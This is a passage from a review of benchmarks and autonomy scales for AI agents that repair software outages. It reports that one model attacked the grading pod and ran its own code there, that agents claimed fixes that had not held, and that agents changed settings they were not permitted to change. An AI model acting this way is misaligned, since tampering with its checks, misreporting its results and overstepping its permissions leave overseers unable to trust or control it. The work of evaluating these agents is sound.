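| GLM | 99.7% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek | 91.4% | 53.0% |
| Kimi | 99.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen | 99.0% | 48.3% |
| MiniMax | 98.3% | 36.8% |

Even when these models correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, they chose an invalid action in 39.5% to 62.0% of incidents. Most of these errors involved DNS, web-request and memory faults, where knowing which service is broken is little help in deciding what to change.

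Qi and colleagues also ran a control without a language model. They applied a short list of fixed rules, such as "if the CPU is saturated, add replicas", to the correct diagnosis and got a valid action 59.9% of the time. The best model, given a correct diagnosis, chose actions about as well as these rules did. That is a poor result for the model, but it also suggests that "cart service, DNS fault" is too coarse a diagnosis to act on, since an engineer would want to know which address lookup was failing before changing anything.

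The test is harsher than real work because the model gets one attempt and no feedback. All 146 Qwen plans that the researchers had graded as valid restored the service when carried out on a live system. But they counted only those plans, so the result doesn't show whether some of the "invalid" plans would also have worked. SREGym lets an agent watch the result and try again, so its 11% to 32% is probably a better guide to performance on a live system, although the models and faults were different too.

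### Checking that a repair lasts

A weak check of whether a repair worked can make agents look much better than they are. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an older benchmark from IBM, a script that kept restarting pods could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems, because restarting the pods cleared the alert and the benchmark counted that as a repair.

Fu and colleagues went furthest in the other direction with Incident-Arena, which has only 20 tasks but runs them on software of realistic size. Thirteen use a workplace chat service modeled on Slack, six use a business management program, and one uses a web shop. The benchmark's "outcome gate" tests whether the service has recovered, and its "safety gate" tests whether the repair was durable and stayed within bounds. The agent has an hour and narrow permissions that vary by task. In some tasks it can only use a few operator controls,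 and in others it can open a shell in selected pods or edit and rebuild one service.

The limits in the outcome gate are based on the same system when it is healthy. Before accepting a task, the researchers checked that a reference repair passed both gates and that doing nothing failed.

The safety gate cuts the pass rate nearly in half. Of the 3,000 trials, 2,129 (71%) passed the outcome gate, which checks whether the service recovered, but only 1,139 (38%) passed both gates. These shares are approximate because the paper's counts don't fully agree with each other (its analysis of failures covers 1,948 trials, which would leave 1,052 passes).

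An agent's own report can't replace such checks. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that an outside process broke the database again about once a second and no repair could hold. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tested the database only once, during a moment when it worked. On the unaltered task, all 17 agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly, so they weren't careless in general.

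The checks also need protection from the agents. An early version of the tasks left out some of the instructions for submitting a repair. Instead of completing the task, Claude Opus 5 attacked the pod that ran the grading software and ran its own code there.

The table gives the results for all ten models, averaged over each model's reasoning settings. The last column is an estimate of how often a model would pass the same task five times in a row.

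| Model | Passed | Five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | 5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | 4% |

The best configuration was GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting. The paper's abstract reports a 64.3% pass rate for it, but the task-by-task results show 36 passes in 60 trials, or 60%.

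The averages obscure large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed every trial on three tasks and none on four. On a task in which messages slow sharply and then storage slows too, it failed all 15 trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13. On another, Astra passed 14 and Opus passed four. A company whose service tends to break in one way would learn more from the per-task results than from the averages.

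### When the right fix still fails

Agents often found the fix but still failed the task. Fu and colleagues had a reference solution for each task, a small set of changes that repairs the system. The agents typically made their first correct change after 3.3 minutes. They made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with a usable record, but only 966 of those 1,638 trials (59%) passed.

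About half of the other 672 failed because the service had not recovered when grading began. In some, a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress. More often, the fault had left damage that no configuration change would clean up, such as a backlog or duplicated records. On Sock Shop, this would be like rolling back the faulty release and stopping there while the front end's repeated requests were still overloading Catalogue.

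Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because of something the agent did besides the fix. In 145 trials, it moved a maintenance job to a time that was also unsafe. In 38, it repaired a database connection pool and then raised its size above the permitted maximum.

Agents that made no further changes after the full fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept changing things. Agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct change passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Fu and colleagues conclude that an agent should test the service under load and otherwise leave a good fix alone. The advice is sensible, but these figures don't prove it. An agent that can see the service is still failing has a reason to keep trying, so the failure may be causing the delay. The researchers ruled out differences in task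 difficulty by comparing trials within each task, but that comparison doesn't rule out this explanation.

Twelve of the tasks contain more than one fault, and on these the agents often made only some of the necessary changes. Of the 595 trials where this happened, 15 passed, and in 549 the agent declared the repair complete. This looks like the same habit that Clark and colleagues saw in diagnosis, where agents settled for the first explanation that fit.

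In 448 failures, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. Where the records show which setting it was, 60% of the changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. In 57 other cases, the agent changed the right setting but changed it too much. The researchers kept the instructions short and the checks hidden, so some agents may not have known that a setting was off limits. A human engineer new to the company could make the same mistake, but would be more likely to ask.

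More reasoning improved the pass rate only slightly, if at all. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The margin of error on that gain runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 14. One model, Muse Spark 1.3, clearly did best at its highest setting. For the others, a company would probably get more for its money by using ordinary software to monitor the service for a few minutes after the agent says it has finished.

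### Newer models and human engineers

The models in the original SREGym test are already old. The benchmark's maintainers also run a public leaderboard for a smaller selection called SREGym-Lite, and *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects each model's best published score as of 15 October 2026. A run succeeds only if the agent both identifies the cause and repairs the system.

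| Model | Agent | Success on SREGym-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

The company that sells Devin Oncall ran those tests itself, but the public leaderboard also shows a perfect score for a competitor, CloudThinker, with GPT-6 Astra, so the result doesn't depend on one vendor's claim. Some of the improvement may come from the agents rather than the models, since the table includes four different agents.

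SREGym-Lite has only 17 faults. By the Wilson formula, a perfect score on 17 independent problems is compatible with a true success rate as low as 82%, and repeating the same 17 faults adds little information about other faults. But the rise from 45% to 100% within a few months is too large to be luck. Current agents can diagnose and repair most ordinary faults in a small system when somebody tells them to look.

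Rachleff and colleagues are more cautious about real companies, which have old systems and huge volumes of monitoring data. They write that agents there still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper. Their remedy is a second agent that checks the first one's reasoning for errors, such as blaming a release merely because it was recent.

Price may determine how widely companies use such agents. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has trained a cheaper model named Scout 1.0 for investigating alerts. *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026) reports the company's claim that, at a high setting, the model is competitive with leading models on SREGym for at most half the cost. The comparison comes from the vendor and lacks absolute scores, so it is better evidence about price than about reliability.

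Few of these tests include people, so it is hard to say whether 60% is good or bad. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It has 106 scenarios on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of them, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

Chen and colleagues tested eight automated systems, six built directly on general models and two database agents that ran on GPT-5.5. The abstract doesn't identify the highest scorer. Of the 848 automated runs, 32.7% diagnosed the failure correctly, 19.6% repaired it and 12.4% repaired it safely, so more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety rule. On the scenarios labeled hard, 7.6% of runs repaired the failure safely.

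The gap between people and agents is so wide that a somewhat better model would not close it. But the study dates from July 2026, and none of the seven models on the SREGym-Lite list is GPT-5.5. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap. They don't seem to have closed it, since *DiagDBench* (2026), a November benchmark with 454 expert-annotated test cases of database problems, again found persistent limitations in the agents it tested. Mistakes may also be especially serious in database repair, because a bad change can destroy data that rolling back the software won't restore.

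### Why the scores don't fit on one scale

Five models appear in both Incident-Arena and the SREGym-Lite list, and their scores are nowhere near each other:

| Model | SREGym-Lite, best published | Incident-Arena, average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77% | 36% |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns, which is reassuring for anyone choosing between them. But neither column gives a definitive success rate for GPT-6 Astra. Some of the difference between the columns arises because one reports the best result and the other averages over reasoning settings, but most of it probably comes from the tests themselves.

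| Benchmark | Problems | What the agent may do | What counts as a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | 90 | Run any kubectl command | The fault is gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | Use narrow permissions set for each task | The service stays healthy for three minutes, the fix survives a restart or a new trigger, and nothing off limits has changed |
| Qi and colleagues | 302 | Propose one action from a list | The action is on the list of valid ones |
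| DBA-Bench | 106 | Read and change a running database | The database recovers or the fault is gone, within safety rules |

Broad permissions can raise or lower an agent's score. They give it more ways to fix a fault, but also more ways to do damage that a lenient check would miss. For example, an agent that restarts every pod in the shop might pass in SREGym but fail in Incident-Arena.

**Time limits** affect some models more than others. In Incident-Arena, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's failures and a quarter of GPT-6 Sol's came from running out of time or steps before declaring the repair finished, compared with about a twentieth of Claude Fable 5.1's. If Incident-Arena had allowed 30 minutes, as SREGym does, instead of 60, the two GPT-6 models might well have done worse. With two hours, they might have increased their lead. In a real outage, the right limit depends on how much each minute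 of downtime costs.

Some benchmarks don't use live systems. In ITBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis worked on with IBM, agents diagnose incidents from recorded evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47% and GPT-5.5 scored 46%. In DBA-Bench, the two GPT-5.5 database agents safely repaired at most 17.9% of their scenarios. The two GPT-5.5 results can't be combined to estimate how often it repairs the failures it diagnoses, because the benchmarks use different systems, faults and grading.

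Small sets of tasks make even comparisons within one benchmark imprecise. On Incident-Arena, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and from 39% to 69% for Claude Opus 5.5. Running the same 20 tasks more often would narrow these ranges only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the researchers chose. SREGym-Lite has the same problem, and its set of faults is also changing. Fu and colleagues recorded 21 faults in it on 21 September 2026, and less than a month later Rachleff and colleagues counted 17.

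## Can agents keep a service running without being told what is wrong?

Agents do much worse when nobody tells them that something is broken. The agent that Rachleff and colleagues tested on SREGym-Lite repaired every fault, but each run began with a fault for it to find. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put ten automated methods in charge of live services for 90 minutes at a time. No method repaired more than an average of 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

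A single-incident test starts with a working system, breaks one thing and ends when the agent reports that it has finished. An engineer on call for Sock Shop for a week has to handle more than one isolated fault. The alert about Catalogue's memory arrives among forty others, most of which need no action. Payment breaks while Catalogue is still slow. The engineer reserves more CPU for Catalogue on Monday, which leaves no room on the same machine for another payment pod on Tuesday. For most of the week nothing is wrong, and the engineer should change nothing.

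SREGym, by Clark and colleagues, imitates some of this with background noise and linked failures, but it still gives the agent one problem at a time. *InfraBench* (2026) grades the state of the system after the agent has finished, because an agent can reach its immediate goal and still increase the damage that a later failure could do.

### How SRE-Marathon works

Each run uses one of three demonstration applications: Online Boutique with 11 services, Astronomy Shop with 20, or Train Ticket with 41. For an hour, a program injects about sixty faults at a rate that rises fourfold. No new faults arrive in the last 30 minutes of the run. The program removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. About six faults are active at once on average, and ten or eleven at the peak.

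The benchmark starts the agent every 120 seconds and gives it 110 seconds to work. Each time, the agent receives every alert so far and any notes it has saved. Nobody tells it when a fault begins or which alerts belong together. The application keeps running between turns, with all the agent's changes in place.

The mix of faults follows a study of serious incidents at one large cloud provider. Code bugs make up 27.0%, failed dependencies 16.4%, infrastructure problems 15.8%, deployment errors 13.2% and configuration bugs 12.5%. Database, network and login problems account for the rest.

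Many of the code bugs arrive in a new release, as they would at a real company. The researchers wrote plausible changes, each with a hidden defect, and checked that they passed the service's automated tests. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects anything that costs less than a dollar. The agent can roll back the release, or edit the source code and deploy a corrected version. An agent tested only on overloaded processors or cut network connections has no faulty release to undo.

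### The Marathon-Score

Tian and colleagues follow each fault through three stages:

- **Correlated:** the agent reports an incident that includes at least one alert from the fault. Each incident counts for only one fault, so putting every alert into one big incident doesn't help.
- **Located:** the agent names the right service and the exact thing at fault, such as a release or a setting.
- **Repaired:** the agent's action restores the service before the fault ends by itself, and the service stays healthy.

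The score for a run with n faults is

Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × (1/n) × Σ (a + ab + abc)/3

where a, b and c are 1 if the agent correlated, located and repaired a fault, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all the faults. The value of d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading a stored password, and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a run on Sock Shop has three faults. The agent correctly groups the alerts about a slow database but gets no further, which earns 1/3. It traces a payment failure to a wrong port but doesn't fix it, which earns 2/3. It traces Catalogue's memory leak to the new release and rolls the release back in time, which earns 1. The average is 2/3, so the run scores 66.7. A single attempt at a forbidden operation, even a blocked one, would halve the score to 33.3.

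The multiplication means a later stage counts only if the agent has passed the earlier ones. An agent that restores Catalogue without naming the cause earns at most a third of a point, but the same repair would count as a full success at maintenance Level 5. An agent that correlated every fault and then did nothing would score 33.3.

### Results

Tian and colleagues tested nine methods built on language models, each with Kimi K2.5 and with GPT-5.6 Luna, and one method with no language model. The table shows averages over the three applications. Except in the Runbook row, every column but the last is for Kimi K2.5. "Harm to users" is the traffic that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, as a percentage of the amount when nobody intervened, so above 100% means users were worse off than with no intervention.

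| Method | Correlated | Located | Repaired | Harm to users | Score | Score with Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 92.1% | 41.3 | 31.3 |
| Runbook (no model) | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 111.0% | 33.5 | n/a |
| ORBIT | 76.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.8% | 25.6 | 25.9 |
| ReAct | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 86.9% | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| RAG | 42.6% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 150.5% | 23.5 | 8.2 |
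| OpsMem | 58.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 124.3% | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| COCA | 57.6% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 132.3% | 19.6 | 28.0 |
| Claude Code | 37.9% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 103.1% | 13.4 | 14.3 |
| Codex | 23.1% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 131.7% | 8.1 | 20.4 |
| OpenSRE | 9.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 3.7 | 8.3 |

Runbook, which came second, is a list of fixed rules. It opens one incident for each affected service, rolls back after errors or slow responses, restarts after pod failures and adds replicas when load is high. It repaired the largest share of faults, but that was only 2.4%, or one or two of the sixty faults in each run.

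Much of Keep-agent's lead also comes from ordinary software. Its rules group alerts into incidents by the service or pod they name, and the language model then diagnoses each incident and proposes a repair. RAG uses the model in the same way but also has it group the alerts. Grouping them with rules instead raised the score from 23.5 to 41.3 with Kimi K2.5 and from 8.2 to 31.3 with Luna. A company could divide the work this way without waiting for a better model.

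Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, and it managed this once with Kimi K2.5 and twice with Luna.

The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, since each row averages three runs. ReAct scored 20.1, 17.0 and 7.3 on Astronomy Shop when nothing changed except the schedule of faults and, in one case, the cluster. In one of these extra runs, it repaired 5.1% of the faults, or about three.

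The harm figures are also noisy. ORBIT never changed anything, yet it shows 7% less harm than no action. OpsMem made only five changes in three runs, yet it shows 24% more. The researchers compared each run with a single recording in which nobody intervened, and two such recordings might differ considerably, though one of OpsMem's five changes may also have done a lot of damage. RAG's 150.5% is harder to attribute to noise because RAG made 68 changes and repaired nothing. With Luna, only ReAct left users worse off, and by less than 1%.

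### Why repairs came too late

Two of the runs included the same kind of fault, a deployment that specifies the wrong container image. The right response is to roll back.

On Online Boutique, the fault hit the checkout service in minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the alerts, named the cause and rolled back in minute 65. The service had recovered by minute 70, two minutes before the fault was due to end.

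On Astronomy Shop, Claude Code also identified the right service. It tried two configuration changes that didn't help, then a third change that the benchmark's safety rules blocked. It rolled back in minute 52. The fault ended in minute 54, before the rollback could take effect.

The second case is much more typical. With Kimi K2.5, most methods that acted aimed more than half of their changes at a service with an active fault, but usually chose a remedy that didn't fix it. Of ReAct's 46 changes, 44 were aimed at faults that nobody repaired. As faults accumulated, the agents mainly wrote more reports. ReAct's reports rose from about four per turn to more than 35, while no method ever averaged more than 5.3 attempts per turn to change the system.

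ReAct did better with less to do:

| Faults in the run | Correlated | Located | Repaired | All three stages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 25.4 |

Overlapping faults probably contribute to the collapse, since an alert was often compatible with several active faults (76% of alerts in one application). But the table can't show how much they contribute, because the shorter runs differed in other ways too. Every fault in those runs stayed active until the end, so ReAct had more time for each repair. Tian and colleagues also changed the cluster, the interval between turns and the choice of faults, and they don't treat the comparison as a controlled experiment.

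### Would stronger models do better?

More capable models could probably keep a service running without being told what is wrong, but Tian and colleagues didn't test any. They chose cheap models because an operations team has to process large numbers of alerts every day, and they kept each run under $8. Kimi K2.5 also did worst in the original SREGym test, so the marathon results are weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 could do in the same position.

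The schedule would still limit a better model. Most methods needed around three minutes to connect a fault with an incident. The agents that Fu and colleagues tested, many of which ran on stronger models, typically took another 3.3 minutes from the start of an incident to their first correct change. At that speed, the faults that last only four or five minutes would end before an agent made a correct change.

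Real faults usually last longer. A shop with a bad release stays broken until somebody fixes it, and few shops break sixty times in an hour. Tian and colleagues say they designed the schedule to put agents under stress, not to reproduce a typical hour of operation. The 2.4% therefore measures the share of faults these agents can repair in a few minutes while several other things are also going wrong, not the share of real faults they would eventually repair.

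The scoring also gives no credit to a diagnosis that describes the right cause in words missing from the benchmark's list, so the agents may have located more faults than the table shows. All the faults are artificial, even those introduced as code. Zhao and colleagues accept fault injection as a way to compare systems, but not as evidence of how a system behaves when failures arise naturally.

Cost need not be a major obstacle to running an agent continuously. Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5 cost $0.72 per run, or about $12 a day.

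### Noisy alerts and false alarms

Another gap is that SRE-Marathon doesn't deduct points when an agent reports an incident that doesn't exist. Agents have many opportunities to make this mistake with real monitoring.

For *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produced tens of thousands a day without failing. Many of these alerts came from limits set too low, such as a warning whenever CPU use passed 40%, or from the company's scheduled nightly restarts. One system had 59,607 alert rules, compared with 44 in SRE-Marathon. The researchers filter the alerts with a small conventional model because a language model would be too slow and expensive to read them all.

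*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to false reports of trouble. In 72 of its 200 computer-network scenarios, a user's ticket described a fault but the network was healthy, so the right answer was that nothing was wrong.

| Agent | Model | Healthy networks on which it reported a fault |
|---|---|---|
| SADE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% |
| ReAct | GPT-5 | 16% |
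| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% |

These shares exclude runs in which the agent ran out of turns without answering. The same agents averaged above 0.9 out of 1 when diagnosing real faults from accurate tickets.

The agents usually disproved the reported symptom, but then kept looking until they found a harmless oddity and presented it as the cause. SADE, which has extra playbooks for recognizing faults, raised the most false alarms, perhaps because the playbooks gave it more things to suspect.

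When the researchers made the tickets vague, so that the user named no addresses or devices and didn't commit to a cause, the average false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%. Claude Code's rate rose from 11% to 74%, and it failed to answer in about half of its runs. Tseng and colleagues conclude that agents cope well with a confident, mistaken report because it contains a claim they can check, such as "the gateway is failing." A vague complaint like "something keeps cutting out" is harder to test.

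Leftover evidence can mislead an agent in a similar way. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, describes Codex investigating an incident that didn't exist. Codex found refused connections in the checkout logs, linked them to a product-catalog pod that had restarted 74 minutes earlier, and wrote a convincing explanation.

When most alerts need no action, even a modest false-alarm rate can make a large share of an agent's reports false. *Bian Que* (2026) describes online systems in which 80% of alerts needed no action before the company introduced its agents. Suppose an agent receives 100 such alerts, recognizes all 20 real problems, and wrongly finds a fault in 17% of the other 80. It opens about 34 incidents, 14 of them false. An engineer who finds that four in ten reports are a waste of time might well start to skim them.

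### Leaving a working system alone

An agent can also make unnecessary changes. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that somebody had already fixed. The agents edited the working code anyway in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, sometimes after noticing that the bug was gone.

Telling the agents that they could also leave the code alone reduced needless edits, but telling them to reproduce the bug first didn't help. With the option to leave the code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no needless edit in 80.5% of cases, up from 65.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini in 88.5%, up from 60.5%. More reasoning made no significant difference, which suggests that the agents had not treated inaction as an acceptable answer.

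The permission also made both models more likely to leave code unchanged when it still needed repair. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this with 150 bugs that had been given a fix that didn't work. Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases with the ordinary instruction and in 81.3% with the permission. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77.3% to 93.6%.

These were coding tasks, and both models are now old, but the same dilemma exists in maintenance. If Catalogue has just been restarted, restarting it again does some harm for no lasting benefit, but an agent that is allowed to do nothing may close the incident without fixing the memory leak. The instruction alone isn't enough, because the agent also has to check the memory trend.

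### What the results mean for maintenance Level 3

The best correlation score in SRE-Marathon, 77.5%, measures something different from the 74% detection score that Zhang and colleagues accepted as enough for maintenance Level 3. In SRE-Marathon, alert rules detected the problems, and the agent only had to work out which alerts went together. Runbook did this for 65.8% of the faults without a language model, and in the two highest-scoring methods, ordinary code grouped the alerts before the model received them.

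Agents have done badly when they had to notice problems themselves. In *DevOps-Gym*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to watch a running program with standard command-line tools and say which kind of problem it had, if any. The best agent was right about a fifth of the time. Many agents took only a single measurement, which can't reveal a memory leak, and some mistook normal variation in healthy programs for a fault. The models are from 2025, so the score is probably out of date.

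These results suggest that conventional monitoring and an agent can together do much of what maintenance Level 3 requires, provided that the alerts are good. The level then applies to the agent and monitoring together, and moving the same agent to a service with poor alerts could lower it. The false-alarm results are a reason not to assign the level to an agent that has only been good at finding real faults. None of these studies reports both missed problems and false alarms for one agent on a live shop.

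A false alarm wastes a few minutes if an engineer reads the report, but if the agent acts on it, the agent may roll back or restart a working service. Keep-agent, the best performer in SRE-Marathon, aimed 46% of its 69 changes at services with no active fault. Some of these changes probably came just after a fault had ended, and others may have targeted a service affected by a fault elsewhere, but nobody was there to stop the mistaken ones.

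## Should a level describe what an agent can do or what it may do?

Zhang and colleagues' scale for maintenance agents grades capability, which is what an agent succeeds in doing when tested. Most of the other scales for these agents grade authority, which is what an agent may do without a new human decision.

Grading systems by their authority to act is an older practice than grading them by capability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded levels of automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea vehicles in the 1970s. The scale ran from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. But most evaluations of AI agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), probably because researchers can run a benchmark without knowing how any company will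 use the agent.

### Able but not permitted, and permitted but not able

Suppose an agent repairs nine out of ten faults when engineers deliberately break a copy of Catalogue. A shop installs the agent with read-only access. On the night of the faulty release, the agent finds the memory leak and recommends a rollback, but nobody reads the recommendation until morning. The shop stays slow for customers all night, even though the agent has the ability of maintenance Level 5.

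Another company has nobody on call, so it lets a much weaker agent run any kubectl command. The agent might be about as capable as the lone GPT-4 Turbo agent that repaired 3 of 18 problems in the 2024 tests. The company's agent acts immediately, and most of its changes either don't help or cause new trouble.

Malik (2026), in *From Reactive to Autonomous*, describes a real case of the first kind in a large cloud network. An AI system's recommendations were 94% accurate, but the main difficulty of the next stage was winning enough trust to let it act alone. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure Networking group, considers such distrust the most persistent barrier to automation. The caution was reasonable, because the network had about 3,000 incidents a day, and a system that acted on every one at that accuracy would have made about 180 mistakes a day. Malik also warns of the opposite problem,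 "authority creep", in which an agent gradually starts taking actions that nobody has validated.

### Google's table of functions

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, splits incident handling at Google into five functions and specifies who performs each.

| Google Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Actuate | Self-direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Automation | Human | Human | Human | Human |
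| 1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 2, partial | Automation | Automation | Human | Automation | Human |
| 3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Human |
| 4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

Actuating means carrying out the change, and self-directing means working through a multi-step incident, choosing each step based on the last result. The original table labels the approval column "Mitigate". The text around the table assigns monitoring at Google Level 0 to humans, which conflicts with the table. The table is more plausible here, since alert rules are much older than AI agents.

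At Google Level 1, the agent tells the engineer that the new release of Catalogue is probably at fault. At Google Level 2, it also prepares the rollback and runs it once the engineer approves. At Google Level 3, it runs the rollback without waiting for approval, because a bad release is a well-defined scenario with a known remedy. If the front end's repeated requests then keep Catalogue overloaded, a person takes over. An agent at Google Level 4 would carry on by itself, trying other remedies and reversing any that made things worse, until the shop was healthy.

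The approval column has no counterpart in the driving levels, because braking can't wait for approval, while a fix for a slow web shop can often wait a few minutes. Google also uses its Level 2 as a fallback when a safety check fails, so that an agent needs approval for an action it could otherwise take alone.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues state a condition for each step up:

- **From Google Level 0 to 1:** tools for monitoring and investigation exist, and engineers use them.
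- **From Google Level 1 to 2:** the agent reliably proposes correct actions, and there is a safe route for carrying them out.
- **From Google Level 2 to 3:** the agent is highly precise and the safety controls are robust. The proof required grows with the risk of acting unsupervised.
- **From Google Level 3 to 4:** the agent can resolve complex incidents from beginning to end.

For the third of these steps, Google compares the agent's choices with records of past incidents that engineers have checked, and requires sustained, statistically significant success. Google doesn't publish a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how well an agent has to do. Up to Google Level 3, the agent gains another function with each promotion, but the last step, to Google Level 4, depends on an ability that an agent might already have at Google Level 1 without being allowed to use it.

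### Authority and evidence

Zhao and colleagues grade an agent by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision.

| Authority Level | What the agent does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, offline analytic | Scores or ranks the data it receives | Interprets the result and acts |
| 1, copilot | Retrieves, summarizes and recommends | Selects the evidence and makes every change |
| 2, read-only investigator | Chooses and runs its own queries | Approves the conclusions and every change |
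| 3, supervised operator | Prepares or executes a limited action that a person has approved | Authorizes the action |
| 4, bounded closed loop | Detects, investigates and takes reversible actions from a pre-approved set | Sets the policy and reviews exceptions |

Each level also has minimum safeguards. A copilot must cite its sources. A bounded closed loop needs a kill switch and canaries, which are trial runs of a change on a small part of the service.

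The authority levels rank some tasks in the opposite order from the maintenance scale. An agent that scales Catalogue to three replicas on an engineer's instruction is at the bottom of the maintenance scale, but it is at authority Level 3 because it changes a live service with approval. An agent that traces slow pages to the new release and reports the cause shows maintenance Level 4 ability, but it is at authority Level 2 because it only reads data.

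Zhao and colleagues grade the evidence for a system separately:

- **E0:** a concept that nobody has validated.
- **E1:** a benchmark, including tests with injected faults.
- **E2:** recorded incidents from a real company, which the system analyzes afterwards.
- **E3:** a deployment or user study, which shows that people use the system but not that services recover faster.
- **E4:** a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm.

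SREGym, Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon all inject their faults, so their results are E1 evidence, however realistic the software.

The researchers then audited 22 systems built on language models. They recorded the authority each system exercised in its evaluation, regardless of what its makers had planned. Fourteen were copilots, six were read-only investigators and none was a supervised operator. The remaining two, Nissist and Stratus, could change a system and reached authority Level 4, but neither has E4 evidence.

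Nissist carries out steps from troubleshooting guides when its software supports them, and leaves the rest to on-call engineers. The evidence for it comes from a study with 20 engineers and five incidents. The title of the paper that introduced it calls it a "copilot", although in the audit it ranks three levels above a copilot. Stratus, which Clark and colleagues also tested on SREGym, can undo its own changes, but the evidence for it comes only from benchmarks.

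The only E4 result in the wider literature that Zhao and colleagues reviewed comes from Narya, an older system that predicts virtual machine failures and acts before they happen. Its makers could compare outcomes in production, which they did over fifteen months, because Narya chooses from a small set of actions with measurable results. The same experiment on a general repair agent would expose customers to the mistakes it was meant to count.

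The grades rank tests by their setting, so a higher grade doesn't mean that a test reveals more about repairs. Nissist's E3 study covered five incidents, whereas SREGym tested Stratus on 90 problems. An engineer who wants to know whether repairs work would learn more from the Stratus test, despite its lower grade. The audit also covers a selection of published research, so it can't show how many companies already let agents change their services.

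Zhao and colleagues treat authority as revocable. If Catalogue's monitoring lost its memory metrics in an upgrade, an agent that had been restarting pods might have to go back to read-only work, even though its model and its capability score from an earlier test had not changed.

### A level written as a contract

Bilal and colleagues turn each level into a list of conditions that software can check. Their ladder has four rungs: a read-only copilot, an analyst that runs its own queries, a planner–executor with limited power to make changes, and a closed-loop controller. In its simplest form, a rung consists of read tools, write tools and gates, which are checks that the agent can't bypass. The full contract for rung k is

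C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)

where T_k is the set of tools, R_k the evidence the agent must collect, G_k the gates, U_k the rules for rollout, rollback and audit, and B_k the budgets. A gate takes the proposed action, the evidence so far, the company's policies and the properties that must stay true, and returns yes or no. An agent fulfills the contract only if its record contains all the required evidence, stays within every budget, shows a yes for every change and follows the rollout and audit rules. By this standard, an agent that fixes Catalogue after skipping a gate has failed.

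A planner–executor contract for restarting Catalogue might look like this. The numbers are examples that a shop would have to set for itself.

| Part of the contract | Restarting Catalogue |
|---|---|
| Read tools | Prometheus queries, traces, Catalogue's logs, the list of pods and the release history |
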